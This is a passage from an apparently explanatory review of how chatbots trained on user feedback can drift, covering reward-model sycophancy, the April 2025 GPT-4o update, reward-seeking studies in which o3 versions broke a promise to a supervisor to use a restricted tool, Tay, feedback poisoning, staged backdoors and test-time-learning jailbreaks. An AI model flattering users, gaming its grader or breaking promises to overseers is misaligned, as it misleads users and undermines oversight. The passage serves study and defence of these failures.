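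The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. It also gave some proper refusals low scores, because users rarely leave hearts on refusals. The team tried to filter out the data that caused this, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

A second round might have corrected the goodbyes, but Han and colleagues did not report one. If users stopped leaving hearts when the chatbot said "bye" in the middle of a conversation, a reward model trained on the new data would give replies with that word lower scores. But users would keep giving hearts to cheerful falsehoods they enjoyed.

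The reward model also predicted well which versions of the chatbot users would like. Across ten earlier versions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. The team therefore recommends using it to help decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety, because its scores mainly reflect a positive tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

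The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

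In a second statement, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not quantify each change's contribution in either statement.

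Before release, the automated tests of behaviour looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update because users had liked it.

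The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that problems with hallucination, deception or personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was subjective and the A/B results were good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

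The published evidence covers one bad update and doesn't show errors compounding over repeated rounds. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ChatGPT conversations, so feedback on a deployed model was used to train a later version, but OpenAI traced the fault to new training choices that took effect in a single round. The model may also have been growing more agreeable through earlier updates, since OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but outsiders can't tell without figures for each version.

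Users' complaints helped OpenAI notice the problem, but its staff chose to withdraw the update, so the feedback loop did not correct itself. The approval signals inside the loop had favoured the sycophantic version. If OpenAI had kept that version and trained the next one on the same kind of approval, the next one would probably have been more sycophantic.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

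Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training with a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false claim. Let p be the chance that the original chatbot agrees. Let β be the strength of training, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the original is lower. If the reward model gives a reply the score s, training multiplies that reply's relative probability by e^(βs). The chance of agreement then changes by

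p(1 − p)(A − C) / (average of e^(βs) over all replies),

where A is the average of e^(βs) over replies that agree with the user, and C is its average over replies that correct the user. This is the small model's formula for one round, with A and C in place of w and r. Agreement increases if A is greater than C. The change is small when p is close to zero, so a chatbot that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, is hard to make sycophantic in this way.

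Weak training makes a model agree with users more often if agreeing replies have a higher average score than other replies, and less often if they have a lower one. With strong training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many low-scoring ones. Repeated rounds with the same reward model add up to stronger training if each round limits drift from the latest version of the model rather than from the original. A model can therefore become less likely to agree in early rounds and more likely to agree in later ones.

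In an invented example, every correcting reply scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10 percent score 5. A chatbot starts by agreeing 10 percent of the time and trains with β = 0.1 in each round. It agrees 9.6 percent of the time after two rounds, about 10 percent after three, and 39 percent after ten.

To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the questions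 where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so an average over all the questions could hide the increase.

The bias toward agreement starts when people choose between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user. A reward model learns both how common and how strong those preferences are, so a few strong preferences for the truth can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a misconception may prefer the reply that shares it. They did not test this, but it would fit the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's visitors, who rate answers to their own questions.

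The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the rest of the training result as little as possible. The developer would need to know which claims are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement. But agreement can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis, and training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking assistant got past its judge.

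### Learning to look for the reward

The goodbyes in Meta's test could come from a simple habit that happened to earn hearts. A model may also learn a more general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, of working out what its grader will score highly and producing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses two examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A program that sends a boat spinning in circles to collect points in a game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does what its developers want.

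Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The more the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

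The researchers applied this method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. In one test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

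Training a model to cheat on coding tests can make it more reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a much smaller change in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose training to cheat had been less effective.

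The o3 run aimed to improve the model's abilities and did not involve rounds of deployment, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, yet follow simpler rules about pleasing users in ordinary chat. If a chatbot did learn to seek approval as a general strategy, users' complaints might correct less than they appeared to. For example, a chatbot that got a thumbs-down for inventing a booking could learn that users check their bookings, and still make false claims about things users don't check.

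The trend in o3 may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

What a model learns may depend partly on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as saying goodbye earns reward only in certain conversations, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn it in all of them. In the mathematical model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers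 can test arguments like this one. Conversations with the public are extremely varied, but neither the o3 nor the Olmo experiment tested what a model learns from repeated training on them.

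## Can a hostile minority change the model for everyone?

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned harmful behavior even though none of its simulated users was trying to corrupt it, and some real users do try. Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false feedback to change what a model learns. Because all users of a released model share the same weights, poisoning could affect people who never rated anything.

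In experiments, a few hundred hostile ratings were enough to change a small language model's answers. Those experiments stopped after one round of training, so they don't show whether honest users would correct the planted error or reinforce it.

### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The company made it talk like a 19-year-old American and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. In some, it agreed with Hitler or called feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it offline.

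Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had told it to repeat with the command "repeat after me", according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Repeating a sentence on request doesn't by itself change a model, so much of this was not learning.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day's events. Users of the message board 4chan started trying to provoke Tay at about 11 a.m. For several hours they got some laughs but, in the blogger's view, did not corrupt it. Shortly before 5 p.m. someone discovered the repeat command by accident, and word spread. The blogger first wrote that Tay had learned the repeated text and reused it in later conversations, but retracted this claim the same day after searching for examples and finding none.

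Tay did post some offensive tweets without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger thought this was an ordinary blunder by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. If so, Tay could have made it before it exchanged any messages with Twitter users. The Verge suspected that some of what people told Tay was "sinking in", but also found that Tay had called feminism a cult and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours.

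The security field tends to explain what happened differently. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, records that hostile users skewed Tay's training data through the repeat command. Microsoft also blamed the inappropriate replies on Tay's learning in its statement at the time. Hostile messages may have entered the data Tay was meant to learn from but had little effect on what it posted that day. Deciding between these accounts would require Tay's code or internal records, which the blogger did not have. Tay shows that hostile users can arrive within hours of a launch, but it is weak evidence that they can retrain a model.

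### Filtering by user

About a quarter of conversations on BlenderBot 3's public website were adversarial. A developer who wants to learn from the rest needs a way to separate them from the adversarial ones. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, introduced SafetyMix, a test of methods for doing this.

The model in SafetyMix is a classifier that labels messages safe or unsafe, not a chatbot. It learns from 200 messages, about ten per user, and the labels the users gave them. Crowdworkers had written the messages for an earlier project, and the researchers simulated hostile users by changing the labels. With only honest users, the classifier's error rate was 4 percent. It rose to 31 percent when half the users were hostile and mislabelled 80 percent of their messages.

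The most successful filter in that test compares users' labels with a model's predictions:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every part.
2. Remove all the labels of any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
3. Among the remaining users, remove each label that disagrees with its prediction, then train the final classifier on what is left.

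This brought the error rate down to 12 percent. Removing individual labels without considering who gave them brought it down to only 19 percent.

A user's record is stronger evidence of hostility than a single disagreement, which is weak evidence. Suppose the predictions are right 80 percent of the time. An honest user will disagree with 20 percent of them, and a user who mislabels 80 percent of messages will disagree with 68 percent. If every user gives ten labels, removing those who disagree at least five times will exclude about 94 percent of the hostile users and only 3 percent of the honest ones.

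Removing whole users without the third step was less effective, with an error rate of 23 percent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to discarding the correct labels that hostile users sometimes give.

The table shows how the combined filter performed against other kinds of hostile behaviour. In each case, half the users were hostile. The last column shows what the classifier could achieve if the developer knew exactly which labels to remove.

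| What the hostile users did | Error, no filter | Error, filter by user and example | Error, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users honest) | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Mislabelled ordinary messages | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Mislabelled messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Gave careless, often random labels | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
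| Sent only hard unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter usually removed more than half of the error. It did slight damage when everyone was honest, because it mistook some honest labels for hostile ones. The filter also depends on correct labels outnumbering false ones. In the main test, 40 percent of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, a classifier trained without a filter did no better than chance, so its predictions would have been useless for judging anyone.

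Data from real users gave the idea some support. The team asked crowdworkers which of 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 were poor. An existing safety classifier identified the poor ones more accurately when it also considered the same person's other messages. However, the team did not retrain a chatbot on the result. When Xu and colleagues later applied a similar filter to BlenderBot 3's thumbs ratings, it improved their reward model only slightly.

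### When filtering makes an error worse

Filtering raised the error rate when hostile users sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked all of them safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a filter, 28 percent with the combined filter, and 38 percent with a filter that removed whole users without checking individual labels.

In this test, honest users sent only ordinary messages, so every label on a hard unsafe message came from a hostile user. The filter set aside each hostile user's labels and predicted them with a model that had learned from the other hostile users' labels. Those labels marked similar messages safe, so the predictions tended to match the false labels. But an honest user who had correctly marked a message unsafe could look mistaken. The filter that judged each label separately found just 12 percent of the hostile labels, and 71 percent of the labels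 it flagged were honest.

About 10 percent of the messages in the original collection were unsafe. If the training sample had the same mix, honest users supplied only about ten correctly labelled unsafe messages, so losing more than a few of them could do a lot of damage to the classifier.

This doesn't explain the whole failure. The filter that removed whole users found 63 percent of the hostile labels and removed no honest ones, yet it had the highest error rate. Ju and colleagues suspect the lopsided labels are part of the problem, which they left unsolved.

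Sincere mistakes could mislead a filter in the same way, and repeated rounds would make this worse. Suppose 60 percent of ratings favour the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, and the filter removes the 40 percent that disagree. The next reward model learns only from ratings that favour that answer, and a pharmacist who objects in the next round looks even more like a hostile user.

### False ratings of a language model's replies

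*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption developers have sometimes made, that a few false ratings will have no effect among millions of honest ones. The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies, as any customer can. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

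The researchers then asked the retrained model to choose between a true statement and a false one. When the false statement was that an invented animal was real, the original model had chosen it 5 percent of the time, and the retrained model chose it 51 or 65 percent of the time, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 percent. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the damage.

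Results were mixed on open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. When the model wrote code, 60 percent of its solutions contained an insecure setting that the hostile ratings had favoured. But the invented animal and the false news didn't appear in its open answers even when 40 percent of 5,000 training examples were hostile. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, 16 percent of answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

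The training method also mattered. In the main experiments, the model learned from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers trained on pairs of replies instead, the model chose the false claim about 11 percent of the time and stated it in 5 percent of open answers. They call the two methods' results comparable, but the effect was much smaller with pairs. The weakness is therefore not unique to one method, though a developer's choice of method may greatly reduce it.

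Honest ratings gave little protection. In the financial news test, 100 hostile examples had a measurable effect, and success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share. Even with 100 ordinary examples for each hostile one, the model chose the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so does not counter the false claim. If a million honest users rate a chatbot but only 50 of their ratings concern an obscure company, 100 hostile ratings would make up two thirds of the feedback on that company. The same 100 would probably matter much less for a common question about ibuprofen, because thousands of honest users might rate the answer.

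These results come from single training runs on small models with simulated feedback, and the researchers tested no defences. A product could limit how much one account contributes, or look for accounts that keep rating the same unusual claim. Comparing users with one another might not help much, because the SafetyMix filter failed when only hostile users had labelled the relevant messages. An obscure subject creates much the same situation, because few other users rate messages about it.

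### Poison at several stages of training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that honest feedback in later training can hide a planted behaviour without removing it.

The researchers studied backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a request contains a particular phrase. Their four models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, learned first from example replies and then from people's preferences between replies. The researchers corrupted the data at one or both stages so that the phrase would make a model comply with harmful requests.

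Corrupting 2 percent of the refusal examples in the first training stage was enough to make a model comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. Preference training on uncorrupted data then reduced that compliance almost to zero in every model, which seemed to remove the backdoor, but a small amount of corrupted data in the preference stage brought it back.

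In the smallest model, corrupting up to 4 percent of the refusal examples had no effect after honest preference training. But corrupting 0.5 percent of them, about 23 examples, along with 1 percent of the preference data made the model comply every time. With reinforcement learning from a reward model, corrupting either stage alone had little effect. Corrupting both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest.

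Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because a developer who tested each stage separately could conclude that neither attack was a threat. The revived backdoors used the same phrase at both stages, so the result applies to one persistent attacker or a cooperating group. When two attackers used different phrases and a request contained both, the model behaved much as it did with the later attacker's phrase alone.

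The most hopeful result came from a three-stage training sequence. Uncorrupted preference training between two corrupted stages suppressed the backdoor from the first stage so thoroughly that the last stage couldn't revive it. However, a backdoor planted in the middle stage persisted into the last.

These were different kinds of training within one process, not rounds of a deployment loop. The researchers also put the corrupted examples directly into the data, which gives an attacker more control than a thumbs-up button does. They point out that some reinforcement learning uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematics answer is right, instead of human preferences. An attacker then has no ratings to falsify, but few answers to chatbot users' questions can be checked this way.

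### Models that learn during a conversation

Some experimental systems use test-time learning, in which a model adjusts a small set of additional weights after each message instead of waiting for the next round. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that keep these changes until the conversation ends. The model learns to predict the user's words, so the user decides what it trains on.

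A language model wrote 100 sequences of 12 messages, with each sequence leading gradually to a harmful request. The researchers sent every sequence to four small models twice, once with learning switched on and once with the weights frozen. Learning raised compliance with the final request by an average of 13 percentage points. When each model had ten attempts at the last reply, the rise was 22 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 20 to 51 percent.

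A control experiment showed that learning from the hostile messages caused most of the increase. When the models answered the same messages but learned from other text, such as harmless questions on the same topic, most of the increase disappeared. The updates produced no consistent increase for hostile conversations that avoided explicitly harmful messages until the end.

Feng and colleagues then tested two defences:

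- An existing safety model, Qwen3Guard, read each message before the system could learn from it. It flagged all 100 hostile conversations before the final request, on average at about the seventh message.
- A second detector looked for changes in the weights that made a fixed set of harmful replies easier for the model to predict. It missed all 73 successful attacks on one model, even after the team recalibrated it.

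The second detector probably failed because each conversation mainly weakened the model's resistance to that conversation's final request, not to harmful requests in general. Screening the messages looks much more promising, but the researchers didn't measure how often it would interrupt innocent conversations or test it against attackers trying to avoid it.

Other users were never at risk in this experiment, because the system discarded the additional weights at the end of each conversation. The danger would spread to them if a developer merged such weights into the shared model, though the damage might be narrow. Feng and colleagues tested one model with the weight changes from one conversation on the harmful requests from the others, without any preceding messages. It complied 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the original model.

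### What repetition adds

Ju and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether errors would compound over repeated rounds or the model would correct itself, and said they had not studied this. The later poisoning experiments did not test it either, since none of them involved releasing a poisoned model to honest users and retraining it on their reactions. The small model can at least show what the answer depends on.

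Suppose that hostile users approve every wrong answer and no right ones, that they rate as often as everyone else, and that honest users approve 80 percent of right answers. How many hostile users it takes to make an error grow depends on how well honest users recognise it:

| Honest users' approval of the wrong answer | Hostile share above which the error grows |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 9% |
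| 78% | 2% |
| 80% or more | Any |

A small minority therefore has little effect on an error that most people notice, but it can change the outcome for one that honest users can barely detect. The calculation assumes that hostile users spread their ratings over all subjects. If they concentrate on one, their influence depends on their share of the ratings on that subject.

If the hostile users leave after planting an error, the error behaves like any other in the small model. It fades if honest users approve it less often than the right answer. If they approve it more often, their feedback reinforces the error and it keeps growing without any further attack. This growth remains hypothetical for planted errors, although the research on sycophancy shows that people prefer some false answers.

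There is slightly more evidence about whether harmful behaviour fades. The blog on Tay quotes a programmer whose own chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He traced them to one vitriolic user and left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversations, the remarks were much rarer but still appeared occasionally. This is an unverified story about a simple program. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that harmful behaviour can fade. In them, honest training reduced a backdoor to almost nothing, but the backdoor still made the next attack easier, so the absence of harmful behaviour from a test may be misleading.

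How long a planted error lasts may also depend on what each round of training reuses from earlier rounds. If a developer trains each version from the previous one's weights, a suppressed behaviour can pass from version to version unnoticed. Meta started each version of its character chatbot from the same general-purpose model, which would prevent this. But Meta also trained on recent conversations, so a poisoned version's replies could carry the behaviour into the next version's training data. Adding feedback to a growing pool makes each new batch of hostile ratings less influential, but the pool also keeps every false rating that got past the filter, and later versions will train on those ratings again.

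## Do small biases grow as users and model adapt to each other?

A chatbot's users change from round to round. Some leave because it serves them badly, some come to believe what it tells them, and some start asking for different things. Each change alters the training data for the next version, so a small bias could grow even if everyone's feedback is sincere.

### People who leave

Suppose a chatbot gives people on warfarin worse advice than it gives everyone else, and some of them stop using it. The next version learns from fewer of their conversations, serves them worse and loses more of them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when such a decline feeds on itself. Their model tracks the size of each group of users:

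users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers.

As the model's loss on a group of users rises, the share of that group who stay falls. In each round, the developer trains a new version to minimise the average loss over all current users, so larger groups have more influence on the model.

One of their examples has two groups with opposite wishes. One group might want short answers, coded as −1, and the other long answers, coded as +1, while the developer must choose one setting for everyone. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their wish, so the developer minimizes the average loss by choosing the average wish. The share of each group that stays is e^−loss. If the groups are the same size, the setting is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37 percent of each stays.

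This balance is unstable. The setting moves towards whichever group is slightly larger. That group then keeps more of its users, so a small gap between the groups grows by about 10 percent per round. The table applies the formulas to an invented case in which the groups start with 1,760 and 1,440 users and each gains 1,000 newcomers per round.

| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
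| Smaller group's share of users | 45% | 37% | 23% |
| Smaller group's loss | 1.21 | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Larger group's loss | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Average loss | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The average loss falls throughout, which hides the smaller group's decline. Newcomers keep the smaller group from disappearing, but its share of the data approaches zero.

For K groups of equal size and equal loss, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the balance is unstable if

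S > K(1 − ν) / |ν′|.

Here ν is the share of users who stay, |ν′| is how quickly that share falls as the loss rises, and S measures how much the groups' losses change when the mix of users shifts. In the example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. The balance is safer if users are slow to leave over poor service, or if improving the product for one group does little harm to the others.

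A minority can also hold its share. Suppose a group starts above some minimum share f of all users and supplies a larger share g of the newcomers. Under a further assumption about the total number of users, it stays above f as long as

share of the group who leave ≤ (g/f) × share who leave the best-served group.

For example, a group that supplies 12 percent of newcomers will remain at least 10 percent of users if its members leave no more than 1.2 times as fast as members of the best-served group.

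The proposed remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the method uses only the losses. It ignores examples with a loss below a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the rest, which gives the worst failures the most weight. With a suitable threshold, this limits the loss of every group larger than a chosen size.

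Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the remedy on a simulated classifier that began with similar accuracy for two groups. Under ordinary training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the remedy, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

They also assigned a thousand crowdworkers to copy out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then asked them to rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. They simulated the repeated rounds from these survey answers because a live experiment would have cost too much. In the simulation, the remedy raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

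This method would pose two problems for a chatbot developer. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that examples planted by an attacker can look like data from a badly served minority, so the method may give extra weight to ratings that a filter for hostile users tries to remove. The method also needs a sound measure of loss. If the developer uses disapproval as the loss, people who are happy with a wrong answer about ibuprofen will count as well served.

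### People who adopt a model's bias

Users who stay may begin to share the model's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with pictures of faces. Fifty people looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

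The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65 percent of new sets "more sad". How much the bias grew depended on how noisy the answers were. It didn't grow when they trained the classifier on nearly perfect labels with the same slight bias, but when they used random labels with that bias, the classifier answered "more sad" every time, much as the model in Taori and Hashimoto's example labels every woman a nurse.

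Fifty new participants, who had shown almost no overall bias when working alone, then judged 300 sets of faces alongside the biased classifier. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51 percent of the time in the first of six blocks and 61 percent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

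The bias did not grow when people took the classifier's place. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the classifier, compared with 11 percent of disagreements with another person. In a further group, the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and "more sad" judgements reached 55 percent in the last block. They reached almost the same level in another group, which saw people's answers presented as an AI's. So both the classifier's stronger bias and people's readiness to follow an AI seem to matter.

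In a test closer to everyday use, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before. The share didn't rise in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns.

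These experiments tested people's judgement and did not retrain a chatbot. Bias passed from people to a classifier and then to a second group of people, but Glickman and Sharot never trained another classifier on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing. Participants also had no way to check their answers, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen can consult a pharmacist.

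Still, the results support the assumption behind Wei and colleagues' simulations of drifting tastes. In the small model, such drift would raise w.

Users may not notice this. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, with help from an accurate, a biased or a noisy algorithm. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had changed their judgements equally. A survey asking users whether a chatbot had changed their views could miss much of its influence.

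### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this mutual influence can make a whole population settle on a false belief that later evidence cannot correct. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how risky a drug combination is. In every round, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The language model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements.

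The trouble is that people treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence again, pass on their increased confidence, and receive it back in the next report. Let a be the weight the language model gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the report, where 1 means as much weight as one's own evidence. Lock-in occurs if

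n × a × b > 1.

With 100 people, weights that both exceed 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above the threshold, old evidence gains weight exponentially as it circulates, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few rounds permanently influence the shared estimate. Below it, the estimate converges to the truth.

This result holds even when no one is biased or acting in bad faith, since everyone's measurements are right on average. It shows that the group never reaches the exact truth, but the estimate could still lock in very close to it because independent errors mostly cancel out. Lock-in would do more harm if early users shared a misconception, because better evidence that arrived later would have too little weight to correct it.

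Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight as a group grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge that don't depend on users, and they say it is an open question how these would interact with the loop.

They then simulated the process in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarised all the opinions, and the 100 copies revised their views after reading the summary. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run that began with two opposing camps, the copies were almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

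No model's weights changed in these rounds, and the simulated people received no new facts. They were all copies of the same model, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's biases. Real users differ more from one another and hear from other sources.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in a year of conversations from the free chat site that was the source of the WildChat dataset. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Diversity was high if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

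The researchers looked for sudden changes in the diversity trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They could test two switches for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4, and on their main measure the trend bent downwards at all three. Over the whole period, however, diversity on this measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

A sudden bend is harder to explain by gradual changes, such as people becoming more familiar with chatbots. But something else may have happened at about the same time, so Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations from this site, and they assume that the site's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general.

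The mix of users may have changed too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Averages across all users changed about three times as much as the behaviour of individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The study also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed many of these requests, but that would not make the remaining users typical.

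*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) suggests another possible cause. It found that later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, and that heavy use was associated with more templated prompts. Such changes could reduce the variety of concepts in a log without changing anyone's beliefs.

Neither study examined the lock-in hypothesis. New users could explain a gradual trend more easily than a sudden change in the trend, unless a new version attracted different people or different tasks. Comparing each user with their own earlier behaviour best guards against this problem, and Qiu and colleagues did this for the most active 1 percent. Diversity declined after updates on all six of their measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was their main measure. The WildChat results are therefore a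 reason to investigate lock-in further, but weak evidence that it is happening. Even a real loss of diversity would not show that users' beliefs had become less accurate.

### Lessons from recommender systems

Researchers have studied such loops for longer in recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts that people see, as Hardt's video platform does. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites work showing that repeated retraining can favour popular items and distort the record of what people like, including an influential simulation, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020). Results about users' opinions are less consistent. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations created echo chambers, studies that found the opposite, and reviews that reached no firm conclusion.

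*EchoTrace* examines recommender systems that contain a language model. Park and colleagues started with real records of which films, books and businesses people chose, then simulated five periods of recommendation and retraining. In the main experiments, each simulated user accepted every recommendation, and the system added those choices to its training data as if they were real. The researchers describe this setup as a stress test, not a realistic product.

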